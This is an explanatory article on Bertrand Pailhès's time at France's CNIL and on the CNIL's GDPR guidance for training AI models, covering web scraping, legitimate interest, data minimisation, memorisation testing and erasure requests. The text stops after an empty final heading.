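# Bertrand Pailhès on Data Protection Law and AI Development

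## Who Bertrand Pailhès is and what is on record

Bertrand Pailhès is a French engineer and civil servant. From November 2019 until 2024 he was director of technology and innovation at the CNIL (Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés), France's data protection authority. Before that he coordinated the French government's strategy on artificial intelligence. The CNIL oversees compliance in France with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. While Pailhès worked there, the CNIL began to explain what the GDPR requires of anyone who trains an AI model. Training means using a program to fit the model to patterns in large quantities of text, images or other records.

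The public record contains almost nothing about his own views on that question. The only statement about the GDPR in his own words comes from a parliamentary hearing in September 2019, weeks before he joined the CNIL, and it does not address model training. There is much more CNIL guidance, which his staff helped prepare and the CNIL published under its own name. How much of that guidance reflects his views depends on when he held the post and what it allowed him to decide.

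### Career

Pailhès is a Mines engineer and a graduate of Telecom ParisTech, an engineering school, and Sciences Po Paris. According to *Bertrand Pailhés*, a speaker biography from the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, he spent his early career at the telecoms regulator ARCEP and in the CNIL's technology expertise department. In 2013 he joined the office of Fleur Pellerin, then minister for the digital economy, and in 2015 he became chief of staff to Axelle Lemaire, secretary of state for digital affairs. Under Lemaire he worked on the Digital Republic Act, which Parliament adopted in October 2016. CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, credits him with leading the act's adoption, while the IAPP says only that he worked on it.

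The IAPP dates Pailhès's start as national AI coordinator to July 2018. On 25 September, his old school, Télécom Paris, reported in *Mounir Mahjoubi nomme Bertrand Pailhès* (2018) that Mahjoubi, by then secretary of state for digital affairs, had appointed him. He worked from DINSIC, the directorate in charge of the state's information systems.

A year into the job, he described it to members of Parliament. The minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019), give the fullest picture of his work before the CNIL. The strategy had €1.5 billion in public funding for 2018 to 2022, a little under half of it for research. Small teams in the ministries carried out the measures, which he tracked in a spreadsheet of about sixty lines. He also handled subjects that no ministry was responsible for, such as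 ethics.

Part of the work was getting data to people who wanted to use it to build AI. The strategy included the Health Data Hub, a platform for opening French health data to researchers and companies, and a call for projects to pool data in other industries. Pailhès considered the quality of French databases in health, energy and transport one of the country's assets. He therefore came to the regulator after more than a year in a job that involved promoting the use of data, though this doesn't show what he later thought the GDPR allowed.

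Pailhès moved to the CNIL in November 2019. Renaud Vedel took over as AI coordinator on 9 March 2020, according to the French AI news site ActuIA, and on 26 January 2023 the French government (2023) announced Guillaume Avrin's appointment to the post. On 16 September 2024, the CNIL (2024) announced that Michel Combot, then general delegate of Numeum, a trade body for the French digital sector, would succeed Pailhès at the CNIL on 1 October. MLex's *Stefanini appointed as new AI and tech director at French privacy watchdog* (2026) reported that Rémi Stefanini was due to succeed Combot on 15 April 2026.

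Pailhès next appears at IGN, the national institute for geographic and forest information, which makes France's official maps. The minutes of its 29 November 2024 board meeting, in IGN's *Délibération du conseil d'administration du 14 mars 2025* (2025), list him under the directorate for operations and territories. Someone else is listed as deputy director, so he was presumably the directorate's head.

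### What his department did at the CNIL

The directorate's main task was to provide technical expertise to the rest of the CNIL. When he left, it had about fifty staff in four departments: technological expertise (where he had once worked), the digital innovation laboratory LINC, a digital department, and the artificial intelligence department.

The AI department dates from January 2023. The CNIL (2023) announced that it would have five staff, both lawyers and engineers, and would be part of the directorate headed by Pailhès, whom it introduced as a former national AI coordinator. The department was to study AI systems and their privacy risks, prepare for the EU's coming AI legislation, help with investigations, and contribute to the work of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. By September 2025, the name of the whole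 directorate included AI, with a CNIL (2025) organisation chart listing it as "Technologies, Innovation and Artificial Intelligence".

The AI department and a separate directorate for legal advice, under Thomas Dautieu, were to write "soft law" together, meaning guidelines and recommendations. The CNIL also paired technical and legal staff to present its first AI recommendations in a webinar on 23 April 2024. The speakers, Leautier and Artola (2024), in *Intelligence artificielle*, were an engineer from the AI department and a lawyer from the economic affairs department. The AI department had its own head, Félicien Vallet, who explained its purpose to the press in Polytechnique Insights' *Is it possible to regulate AI*.

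The CNIL's college, the body of commissioners who make up the authority, sits above the directorates. There is one documented case of the college handling a policy paper of this kind. The law firm Vigo's *Reconnaissance faciale* (2019) records that the college examined the CNIL's paper on facial recognition on 7 November 2019, eight days before publication. The college may well have examined the AI recommendations too, but no source found confirms which body formally adopted them.

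Pailhès stood between the people who drafted and the people who approved, and he shared the drafting with another directorate. A director in that position normally has real influence over priorities, staffing and what goes up for approval. He cannot settle the CNIL's reading of the law alone, and the lawyers under Dautieu had at least as much standing as he did on questions such as which legal ground covers training a model. No published draft, memo or recollection shows which passages, if any, came from Pailhès.

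### His own statements

The traceable record is short.

| Type | Date and venue | What survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parliamentary hearing | 26 September 2019, the parliamentary office for science and technology assessment | Full minutes (Assemblée nationale) |
| Slides | Same hearing | The deck, with no mention of the GDPR |
| Slides | Undated, July 2019 or later, on the website of a regional state office in Centre-Val de Loire | The deck, with no mention of the GDPR |
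| Panel | 2022, IAPP Data Protection Intensive: France, "Building Privacy Technology into Your Programme" | Title only (IAPP) |
| Panel | 2023, IAPP Europe Data Protection Congress, "AI Beyond Privacy: Solving the Governance Dilemma" | Title only (IAPP) |
| Press interviews | None found | |
| Signed articles | None found | |

The two empty rows may reflect an incomplete search. Press archives and professional journals have not been fully searched, and a man who spent nearly five years in that job may well have given an interview. Pailhès was the director responsible for the CNIL's first draft guidance on AI, and he appeared on the 2023 panel about a month after its release, but no recording, transcript or report of what he said has turned up. The panel's title suggests a discussion of who should govern AI and how much of that privacy law can do. Organisers often write such titles, so this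 one is not good evidence of his own position.

At the hearing, Senator Stéphane Piednoir asked how the state could win the public's trust when AI depends on masses of data and the French are reluctant to hand theirs over, as the resistance to the Linky smart electricity meter had shown. Pailhès, answering "as an observer of digital policy for some years", said Europe's strategy was to build trust through regulation. He said the GDPR raised many questions but fundamentally pushed Europeans to have rules and apply them, and that people would share their data more easily if they saw it was really protected. He added that the market left to itself would feed the distrust Piednoir had described. He qualified his answer with what he called the privacy paradox, that people worry about their data but still give it away for a free service.

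Pailhès was a government official defending a European policy in a few sentences, in reply to a question about public opinion. He was reasoning about people who choose whether to share, and he did not directly discuss developers who collect what people have already posted without asking them, as companies usually do when they train language models on the web. At the same hearing he said that Europe would have to balance its wish to set a standard against the competitiveness of its companies. He was discussing the AI law that the incoming president of the European Commission had just promised, and he did not apply the point to the GDPR.

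Some statements from the same years are easily mistaken for his. Marie-Laure Denis, the CNIL's president, gave the opening statement when a National Assembly mission on AI and personal data heard the CNIL on 11 September 2023. The text, Denis (2023) in *Intelligence artificielle et protection des données personnelles*, contains her views and the CNIL's.

### The terms of the law

The CNIL texts use a few GDPR terms, which one example can explain. Suppose a running club posts its race results online, including the line "Claire Martin, 41, Tours, 10 km in 52:14". A company copies the page, along with millions of others, to train a language model.

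That line is personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It is still personal data in the training set, even though anyone could already read it on the club's website. The CNIL notes in its *AI system development* (2026) that training datasets sometimes include "data on real people". The line would also be personal data if the club had printed a bib number instead of a name and published the list of runners elsewhere, because someone could still work out who ran that time.

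Claire Martin is the data subject, the person the data relate to. The company is the controller because it decides why and how to process the data, and it is responsible for compliance. The running club is also a controller for its own publication of the results.

The company also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or legitimate interest. The company has no contract with Claire Martin, and to rely on consent it would have to find and ask millions of people like her. Private developers therefore tend to use legitimate interest, which needs no consent but requires a lawful interest, a real need for the data and a fair balance between that interest and the rights of the people concerned.

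Whichever legal basis the company picks, it must also follow the rule of data minimisation, which means the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. It is hard to see why a model meant to learn French grammar needs Claire Martin's age and race time. Which data the company may use depends on the purpose, and according to the CNIL's *AI*, a guide to GDPR compliance, the developer must define that purpose at the design stage, before training starts.

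### The CNIL's texts, during and after his tenure

When the CNIL announced its AI department in January 2023, it also launched a programme of work on training databases. Organisations had been asking it whether they could lawfully build them. The CNIL published most of this work as how-to sheets, which are recommendations it issued first as drafts for public consultation and later in final form.

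With Pailhès as director:

- 16 May 2023: the CNIL announces its AI action plan, the CNIL's *Artificial intelligence*. The date comes from EFDPO's *CNIL Publishes AI Action Plan* (2023), a notice by a federation of data protection officers.
- October 2023: the first draft how-to sheets go out for consultation. The CNIL presents them as its first answers for "innovative and privacy-friendly AI" in another CNIL page titled *Artificial intelligence*.
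- April 2024: the first recommendations appear in final form, as eight sheets.
- 10 June 2024: a second consultation opens, with drafts that include legitimate interest and web scraping, the automated collection of content from websites.

After his departure:

- 7 February 2025: recommendations on informing people and on the exercise of their rights, in the CNIL's *AI and GDPR* (2025).
- 19 June 2025: the final sheets on legitimate interest and web scraping. *AI & GDPR* gives both this date and that of the consultation a year earlier.
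- 22 July 2025: the last of the development sheets, on when the GDPR applies to a trained model, on security and on the annotation of training data, in the CNIL's *AI* (2025).

The CNIL wrote every item on the list. Pailhès was running the directorate whose AI department helped with the first four when they appeared, so it is fair to say that he played some part in the process. It would be a guess to say that he personally held the views in them. Someone else was running the directorate when the last three appeared.

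The drafts of the June 2025 sheets date from Pailhès's time as director, but Combot had held the post for more than eight months when the final versions came out, and the CNIL had a year of consultation responses to work through. Neither the changes between draft and final text nor the decisions to leave something unchanged can be attributed to Pailhès.

The 2023 programme covered the data used to train models and expressly left the models themselves for separate work. In December 2024, after Pailhès had moved to IGN, the EDPB adopted an opinion that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data, because models can memorise parts of their training data, which people can sometimes extract. The CNIL's final recommendations on this point came seven months later and drew on that opinion.

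## Scraped training data and legitimate interest

There is no traceable statement by Pailhès on scraped data or the legal basis for training a model. The positions below are the CNIL's, taken from its June 2024 drafts, written while he was in his post, and its final texts of June 2025, by which time he had left it.

### Why public data still needs a legal basis

Claire Martin's race time is still personal data after a company copies it from the running club's website, so the company needs its own legal basis for using it. The CNIL normally holds the organisation that scrapes the data or orders the scraping responsible for the reuse, not the site's host.

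The CNIL took this position on scraping before it wrote anything about training data. The law firm Hunton's *CNIL Publishes Guidance on Web Scraping* describes guidance of 30 April 2020 for companies that collected phone numbers from small ads and online directories and used them for marketing. Inspections in 2019 had prompted the guidance.

Scraping isn't unlawful in itself, however. The CNIL calls for a case-by-case analysis in its final sheet on the subject, translated into English as *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026). It has ruled out scraping by public authorities looking for offences where no law provided for it, but has accepted searches of the internet for leaked information under strict safeguards. It has also asked for a dedicated law on scraping, which France doesn't have, so for now it applies the general rules.

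Developers who scrape data can rarely ask for consent in practice, because they often have only a username. Civil society groups argued in the consultation that developers should ask anyway, and that the data of users who agreed would be enough to train on. Companies objected that the GDPR doesn't rank consent above legitimate interest. In its summary of the responses, *Synthèse des contributions* (2025), the CNIL agreed with the companies but added that developers who can't meet the conditions for legitimate interest will need consent, which means they can't collect the data if they have no way of contacting people.

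### The three steps of the test

Suppose a company in Lille wants to sell retailers a French language model that answers shoppers' questions. To train it, the company plans to scrape public forums about cooking, home repairs and living with diabetes. To rely on legitimate interest, it must meet all three conditions in the CNIL's final text on the test, titled *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026) in English.

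To rely on legitimate interest, an organisation must have an interest that is lawful, clearly defined, and real rather than speculative. The interest is the broader benefit the organisation hopes to get, as distinct from the specific purpose of the processing. The CNIL's examples include scientific research, fraud detection, improving a product and offering a chatbot. A commercial interest also qualifies unless it is contrary to the law. Developing an AI system does not qualify if the system has no connection to the organisation's activities or if the organisation couldn't legally deploy it.

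The Lille company passes easily. If it were building a general-purpose model with no particular use in mind, the CNIL would expect it to state at least whether the aim was commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model was for its own use or for others.

The scraping must be necessary, meaning that it serves the legitimate interest claimed and that there is no less intrusive way to achieve it. The CNIL reads this condition together with data minimisation. It accepts that training can require very large datasets, but it wants developers to choose the technique that gets a comparable result with the least personal data, and it warns against using deep learning by default.

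That warning has little effect on language models, because there is no serious alternative to deep learning for building them. The condition matters more for what goes into the dataset. The Lille company can plausibly argue that it needs forum posts, because people there describe a leaking tap in ordinary French, but it would struggle to show that it needs their usernames, phone numbers or email signatures.

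The company must then balance the benefits of its project against the effects on the people whose data it uses, which is the most difficult step.

When the benefits are weighed, an interest counts for more if the public shares it than if it only enriches a single firm, and for more if it is precise than if it is vague. The CNIL lists "developing new systems and features for users" among interests that are legitimate in principle, yet gives "providing new services to its users" as an example of one too broad to carry much weight. A developer's description of its interest can therefore satisfy the first step of the test but weaken its case at the third.

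The effects include loss of privacy, data leaks and the difficulty of exercising rights over a trained model. The CNIL also counts self-censorship, since people may post less if they believe machines collect everything they post. The developer must also consider harms from later use, such as discrimination or false statements about real people, if they stem from how it built the model.

The CNIL also considers people's reasonable expectations. For data found online, it looks at whether the post was open to everyone, what kind of site it was on, what restrictions the site had set, and what relationship, if any, the person has with the developer. It is fair to treat an article on an open blog as public, but it may not be fair to treat a post on a social network with restricted access that way.

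If the balancing test goes against the developer, extra safeguards can change the result. The CNIL suggests replacing names with codes soon after collection, using synthetic (artificially generated) data where this doesn't hurt performance, removing duplicates to make the model less likely to memorise the data, and letting people opt out in advance without giving a reason.

In the CNIL's examples, the developer of an image generator probably can't rely on legitimate interest if it scrapes indiscriminately, doesn't exclude sites such as pornographic ones, takes no steps against memorisation and describes its purpose as "the provision of new services". The developer of a text model generally can if it uses only freely accessible sources that people have clearly made public, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources in a public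 privacy policy.

The Lille company could fit the second description if it drops the diabetes forum. It would still be in a weaker position than a social network training on its own public forum, another of the CNIL's favourable examples. The network can put a notice and an opt-out link on its homepage, where its users will see them, but people who post about leaking taps have no reason to visit the Lille company's website.

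### What a scraper must do

Additional rules apply to scraping. Some are obligations that follow from data minimisation, which a developer must meet whatever other measures it takes. Others are safeguards for the balancing step. The table combines the CNIL's final positions with the list of mandatory measures in *AI & GDPR*.

| Obligations | Additional safeguards |
| --- | --- |
| Set precise collection criteria before starting | Exclude a fixed list of especially intrusive sites by default |
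| Filter out categories of data the project doesn't need; where filtering is impossible, exclude the types of site that contain them | Collect only what a visitor can read without an account |
| Delete irrelevant data that gets through | Publicise the collection, including the sites scraped |
| Stay away from sites that object through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA | Follow objections in a site's terms of use |
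| | Offer opt-outs, if possible before collection |

A robots.txt file lists the parts of a site that automated programs should leave alone, and a CAPTCHA is a test meant to admit only humans. The CNIL says that the measures in the right-hand column are not mandatory as such, but that a developer may need some of them to pass the balancing test. Terms of use are binding in any case if the developer has accepted them as a contract.

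The Lille company might collect only public threads in French, from named forums, on cooking and home repairs, and leave out profile pages and the diabetes forum. Some of these threads could still contain sensitive data, which include information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. If a cook mentions her own diabetes in a thread about desserts, the company must delete the remark once it knows about it, unless it needs the information and one of the GDPR's exceptions for sensitive data applies.

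The CNIL's treatment of such stray remarks is one of the more contestable parts of its position. It relies on a 2019 judgment in which the EU Court of Justice limited search engines' duties over sensitive data to what their responsibilities, powers and capabilities allowed. The CNIL applies the same reasoning to developers whose tools don't target sensitive data. Critics in the consultation replied that the court had taken account of search engines' role in informing the public, and that a company training a model has no such role. They also pointed out that European authorities disagreed on the judgment. The CNIL kept its interpretation. Without it, one overlooked remark about someone's health could put a developer in breach, and scraping the open web would be close to impossible.

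### From the drafts to the final texts

Of the 62 responses the CNIL received, 28 came from private companies, 11 from professional bodies, 4 from law or consulting firms and 3 from civil society associations. The rest came from researchers, a think tank, public administrations and individuals. The consultation closed on 1 October 2024, the day Combot was due to take over.

The most important change tightened the rules on scraping sites that object to it. In the drafts, avoiding sites that clearly objected was an additional safeguard. Some contributors wanted this and most of the other recommendations to become mandatory. The CNIL agreed in part and required developers to respect robots.txt files and CAPTCHAs, because both are widespread and clearly express a site's refusal. It kept respecting terms of use as a recommendation, after one contributor said developers could not practically exclude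 sites that objected only there.

Other changes helped developers. The drafts had recommended collecting only data that was freely accessible and that people had "manifestly" made public. Two contributors called this technically impossible, and another noted that the GDPR applies the "manifestly" condition only to sensitive data. The CNIL agreed that the wording could be too restrictive, since a developer would have to analyse each user's intentions. It now recommends collecting only content that a visitor can see without an account, provided people know they are making it public. But the older wording still appears in the favourable examples, including the one about a text model, so a cautious developer may still feel bound by it.

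The CNIL also stated more plainly that commercial interests can be legitimate, and added worked examples and criteria for judging expectations. It shelved a proposed voluntary register of organisations that scrape data to develop AI, which might have helped people find out who had collected their data. Many of the companies that might have been listed opposed it, and the CNIL concluded that too few would sign up for it to be useful.

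It refused several larger requests:

- Some contributors wanted a ban on scraping, or at least on using legitimate interest to justify it. The CNIL kept its case-by-case approach.
- Some wanted developers to consider only the risks of the development phase. The CNIL insisted that they also consider risks in use that are inherent in how they built the model.
- Several argued that an opt-out without reasons went beyond the GDPR. The CNIL kept it as a possible safeguard.
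- Others wanted the same recommendations to cover scraping for every purpose. The CNIL kept them to AI training data, while saying they could be relevant elsewhere.

Companies kept legitimate interest, the legal basis they needed to train on scraped data, but with more conditions than many of them had asked for, so neither side got what it wanted on the main question.

These were French positions, and the law firm Skadden's *CNIL Clarifies GDPR Basis for AI Training* (2025) noted that the CNIL recognised the lack of a common EU position. On 7 July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of one, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), for public consultation. The guidelines use the same three-part test and mention criteria set in advance, filters and the exclusion of sites that clearly oppose scraping. But the summary presents these as measures a controller "could"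 take to meet its duty of minimisation, which is less strict than the CNIL's obligation to respect robots.txt.

### Do people expect this, and can anyone comply?

Most contributors who discussed expectations thought that people could not reasonably expect developers to scrape their posts for AI training, because they have no relationship with the developer and nobody tells them about the scraping. Someone who posts on a forum may expect a search engine to index the page without expecting it to become training data. Contributors also argued that nobody could have foreseen such use before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. One respondent disagreed, saying that people have known of this use since then.

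The CNIL answered that people's expectations depend on the circumstances, and that people may now be aware that others can collect and reuse what they put online, though not in every situation. It added that scraping a site despite its robots.txt file or CAPTCHA can never fall within those expectations.

This answer is reasonable for a post written on an open forum last year, but weaker for one written in 2012. The CNIL doesn't list a post's age among its factors, although the argument about ChatGPT was about timing and old forum threads make up a good part of what a scraper would find. The rule on robots.txt doesn't solve this problem, because the file expresses the wishes of whoever runs the site, and Claire Martin can't edit the running club's file. In *How to prevent data extraction bots from collecting publicly available data*, the CNIL's own innovation laboratory calls the available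 methods of refusal "fallible" and "unsuitable for personal data".

The other main objection was that the safeguards can't work at the scale of the web. Contributors doubted that there were effective ways to filter data before collection. They asked how anyone could tell which data were irrelevant to a general-purpose model, and considered immediate deletion disproportionate given the volume of data. Many also rejected opt-out lists, since a developer who doesn't know who wrote a post can't match it to a name on a list.

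A civil society association agreed that developers couldn't reliably separate sensitive data from the rest, but concluded that until they could, the law shouldn't allow large-scale collection of personal data online.

The CNIL responded that developers who can't pick out children's data or health data item by item must exclude the kinds of site where such data are concentrated. This filter is cruder, but any developer can apply it, and it would exclude the diabetes forum. It wouldn't catch the remark in the dessert thread. The company has to delete that remark only once it knows about it, and it won't often know if it doesn't look. On opt-outs, the CNIL only encouraged developers to work on technical solutions. The obligations are therefore workable largely because the CNIL accepted that some unwanted personal data would get through.

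### The Kaspr fine

Kaspr, a French company, sold a Chrome extension that gave customers the professional contact details of people whose LinkedIn profiles they were viewing. It built its database from LinkedIn and other websites, such as domain name directories. The CNIL fined Kaspr €240,000, according to the CNIL's *Aspiration de données*. The decision dates from December 2024, after Pailhès had left the CNIL.

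The CNIL found that Kaspr had no legal basis for collecting details that LinkedIn members had chosen to show only to certain people. Kaspr had a commercial interest, but those members had used LinkedIn's settings to indicate that they didn't want their details widely shared. The same reasoning would count heavily against the Lille company if it created an account to scrape a forum's members-only section.

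Kaspr gave customers the contact details of particular people. This is a more direct intrusion than training a language model on their posts, which Kaspr did not do. The case is good evidence of how the CNIL treats data that people have tried to restrict, but much weaker evidence of how it treats posts they left open to everyone.

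## Data minimisation and people's rights in trained models

Pailhès has made no traceable public statement on data minimisation or people's rights over trained models. The CNIL addressed these subjects in its April 2024 recommendations and a summer 2024 draft on rights, both issued while he was director, and in final texts issued in 2025, after he had left that post.

### Minimisation with a very large dataset

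Data minimisation seems hard to reconcile with how companies train language models. The rule limits developers to the personal data their purpose requires, but models generally improve with more text, and nobody can say beforehand which sentences will matter.

The CNIL says data minimisation sets no maximum size for a dataset. In its summary of the recommendations, it asks developers to first identify which personal data are useful, then use technical means to collect only those. Developers therefore have to justify the volume of data, which may still be enormous.

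In their April 2024 webinar, Leautier and Artola said the developer starts with the choice of model, asking whether a simpler one would perform as well or whether an existing pre-trained model would do. One of their examples is a system that counts standing passengers in a tram from security camera images. It could analyse each passenger's posture, or avoid that analysis by detecting everyone in the picture and working out the number standing from the number of seats.

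The developer then selects the data, deciding how many people to include, how far back to go, how much detail it needs and whether artificial or anonymised data would be enough. After collection, it cleans the dataset and looks for the features that help. It can also use active learning, which picks out useful examples during training, to get the same performance from less data. The CNIL recommends testing these choices in a pilot study, preferably without real personal data.

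The developer sets one retention period for building the system and another for maintaining it, for example to check for bias. Between the two it sorts the data again, and at the end it deletes or anonymises what is left. In February 2025 the CNIL said that developers could justify keeping datasets longer if they had required a large scientific and financial investment, provided the data was secure.

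The Lille company could follow all this fairly easily. It could take an existing model, adapt it with forum posts about cooking and home repairs, and run a pilot to see how many threads it needs. A company building a model for every possible use has a harder time showing that any text is irrelevant, because a model can learn something from almost any text. For such a company, minimisation depends heavily on how it defines its purpose.

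### Stating a purpose when the uses are unknown

If the developer knows what its system will do, as the Lille company does, the same purpose can cover training and use. For a general-purpose model, Leautier and Artola explained that the developer must state the type of system and the functions that are technically feasible. Calling it "a generative AI model" is too vague, but describing it as a large language model that can answer questions, draft emails, translate, summarise and classify text is precise enough. Researchers can start with a looser description and add detail as the project advances.

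The CNIL also encourages, but does not require, developers to state the riskiest capabilities they can foresee, the functions they have excluded by design and the conditions of use.

The CNIL holds that the requirement still applies to AI but has to be adapted, even though models acquire abilities nobody planned. That reading of the law is reasonable, but the description the CNIL accepts would fit nearly every large language model on the market. The public can learn from it roughly what a company is building, and it rules out very little data. A list of excluded functions would be more restrictive, but the CNIL lets developers choose whether to provide one.

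### When a public notice is enough

The GDPR normally requires developers to inform each person whose data they use. Developers can publish a general notice instead if contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort. The CNIL says this is often the case for scraped data without names, since the developer would have to collect more identifying information just to contact people.

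Some companies wanted the CNIL to presume disproportionate effort for all large language models. In its summary of the responses on information and rights, the CNIL said that the volume of data alone was not enough. It accepted the disproportionate effort exception for a developer that lawfully collects low-risk data from many websites, such as open encyclopedias, where people must know that anyone can read what they write.

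It conceded more on sources. Many contributors had objected that naming the pages they scraped would expose trade secrets or help attackers extract data from the model. The final text requires a developer with few sources to identify them in most cases, but one with a great many can usually describe the categories and perhaps name a few examples. The Lille company would therefore have to list its forums, while a company that scraped millions of sites would not. As a result, the largest collections come with the least precise notices, and Claire Martin would have little chance of learning that the running club's page was in one of them.

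The CNIL also recommends that developers wait a reasonable time between giving notice and starting training, because objecting is much easier before the model exists. It lets the developer decide how long to wait.

### When the model itself contains personal data

People have rights over a training dataset whenever it contains their personal data, but they have rights over the model only if it isn't anonymous. Training a language model adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to capture patterns in the training texts rather than storing the texts in a file. Sometimes the parameters capture a passage so closely that the model can reproduce it, which is called memorisation.

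The European test comes from the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the board adopted on 17 December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. A model designed to give out personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant:

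- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident.

The assessment must consider all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A developer can't pass by promising not to look, but it doesn't have to defeat an attack that nobody would plausibly attempt.

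The EDPB considers that unlawful training should not affect a model's later operation if the developer first makes the model truly anonymous and that operation involves no personal data.

The CNIL turned the test into a procedure in July 2025. In the English version, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), it tells developers to look first for signs of memorisation. These include names or faces in the data, as well as rare or duplicate records, which models tend to memorise first. The risk also rises if the model has many parameters for the amount of data, if the developer fine-tuned it on personal data, or if it is meant to generate material like its training data.

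One of the CNIL's examples is a model that recognises household appliances from electricity readings. If only a few homes in the training data have a certain appliance, the model may give noticeably higher confidence scores to readings from those homes than to others. Someone who compares the scores can work out which households were in the dataset. This is called a membership inference attack, and it works even though the model never outputs anyone's data.

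In most cases the developer must then attack its own model, starting with easy methods and moving to harder ones. If a realistic attack extracts personal data, the GDPR applies. If an attack fails, the developer has learned only about that type of attack. The CNIL says elsewhere in its guidance that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures.

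A developer whose model is subject to the GDPR can still put it inside a system that blocks extraction of personal data, for instance by filtering outputs and preventing any access to the model itself. If attack tests on the whole system show that the remaining likelihood of extraction is insignificant, the use of that system may fall outside the GDPR, though the model does not. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) describes a project that the CNIL launched with three partners, including the French cybersecurity agency, to build an auditing tool that makes such tests easier.

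A developer may conclude in good faith that its model is anonymous and later learn that a new technique can extract data from it. The CNIL says the developer isn't necessarily at fault if its analysis was sound and the advance was unforeseeable. The developer must still treat the extraction as a possible data breach, and in serious cases the CNIL may order it to retrain or withdraw the model.

### One erasure request

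Suppose the Lille company overlooked the cook's remark about her diabetes in the dessert thread and trained its model on that remark. She then asks the company in writing to erase it. The steps below follow the CNIL's final recommendations, titled in English *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026).

The company first has to find her in the dataset. If it removed usernames after collection, it may be able to show that it can't identify her, in which case it has to tell her so. She can then help by sending her old username or the address of the thread. The company may ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts that the post is hers.

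Whether the cook's help is enough depends on what the company kept. In its summer 2024 draft of *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), the CNIL said that scrapers "must retain" the addresses of the pages they collected. The final text only suggests an index of addresses as one way to search a huge dataset. The CNIL also doesn't require a developer to keep identifiers solely to answer requests. The more thoroughly the company has minimised its data, the harder it is to find the cook's remark.

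Once the company finds the remark, it must delete it from the dataset, because the remark reveals her health and no exception applies. If it has shared the dataset, it must also notify the recipients, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

The company can then test the model by feeding it the beginning of her post and seeing whether it completes the rest. If the company no longer has the training data, it can ask her for prompts that she thinks reveal the memorisation, though that is a lot to ask of someone without technical knowledge. The answers can also mislead. The model may generate a plausible sentence about a diabetic cook without having memorised her post, or the chatbot may have fetched the thread through a web search, in which case somebody else may be responsible.

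The CNIL accepts that developers generally can't yet find everything a model has memorised about a person without that person's help. If a developer can neither confirm nor rule out memorisation, the CNIL recommends telling the person that memorisation is "not impossible".

If the model did memorise the remark, the company has two main remedies. The first is to retrain the model on the corrected dataset, which is the CNIL's default as long as the company still has the data. It can retrain once for several requests. The normal deadline is one month, which the company can extend by two months for complex or numerous requests if it informs the cook. After retraining, it must supply the new version to its customers.

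If retraining would be disproportionate, or can't happen in time, the company can filter the chatbot's output. It has to show that the filter is effective and that users can't bypass it. The CNIL prefers a general filter that detects personal data over a list of people who have complained, because such a list can reveal who is on it. If the chatbot behaves oddly whenever someone mentions the cook, an attacker may infer that she objected.

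The company can refuse to change the model if the burden outweighs the harm to her. The CNIL gives two examples:

- A public figure asks a developer to erase him from a large language model that correctly describes his public functions. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse.
- A policyholder discovers that an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of his claim. The developer must in principle offer a solution.

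The cook's situation is closer to the policyholder's, since the remark concerns her health and the public doesn't need to know it. The company would probably have to filter the remark from the model's output at once and leave it out of the next training run. Her case would be weaker if nobody could connect the post to her.

A developer can also refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, or that it received by mistake because another organisation is the controller. Researchers can refuse if a request would make their work impossible or seriously hinder it. The developer must explain any refusal, and the CNIL warns that a refusal justified today may no longer be justified once techniques improve.

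### Access, rectification and objection

If the developer can identify a person in a dataset, that person can obtain a free copy of their data, including any labels the developer attached, and the available information on where the data came from. For a generative model, the developer should give the person the findings of its investigation, with examples of outputs that contain their data.

Rectification covers wrong labels in a dataset. It can also matter when a model produces falsehoods about a real person, such as an invented crime. The CNIL treats the harm from such errors as a reason to grant a request.

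The right to object applies when the developer relies on legitimate interest, as most scrapers do. The person gives reasons related to their own situation, and the developer must stop using the data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The CNIL draft gave the example of a person objecting to the use of things they wrote online as a minor.

### How serious is the risk of extraction?

Several respondents to the CNIL's questionnaire on AI models took roughly the view that data extraction works only in the laboratory. If so, many of these safeguards protect people from very little. The respondents said that attacks require rare skills, a good deal of money and sometimes part of the original training data, and that an attacker often can't tell a real phone number from an invented one without checking it elsewhere. One criticism was that the studies the CNIL relied on were done under very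 specific conditions and recovered little data.

Other answers described more ordinary dangers. A fraudster who already has customers' email addresses might extract their purchase history from a model trained on after-sales records and use it to impersonate the shop. An employer with no special skill might ask a model about a candidate's criminal record. Respondents also noted that attacks are easier when the developer has published the model's weights (its parameters), and that a search engine can help attackers verify the model's output.

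The questionnaire drew only 27 responses, 17 of them from private companies. Most respondents had legal jobs, and none had a technical role directly concerned with information security. Their answers are useful evidence of what compliance would cost, but weak evidence of how hard the attacks are. The extraction research the EDPB cited dates from 2015 to early 2024. It shows that extraction is possible from some models, but it is too old to show how much personal data anyone could extract from the models companies sell now.

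Respondents made a stronger case about the limits of testing, since a successful attack proves that there is a risk but a failed one doesn't prove that there is none. Five respondents said the CNIL could not set a numerical threshold below which a model would count as anonymous, and four said it could. The CNIL's guidance contains no such threshold, so two developers could run the same tests and reach different conclusions.

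### Cost, and whether a filter is erasure

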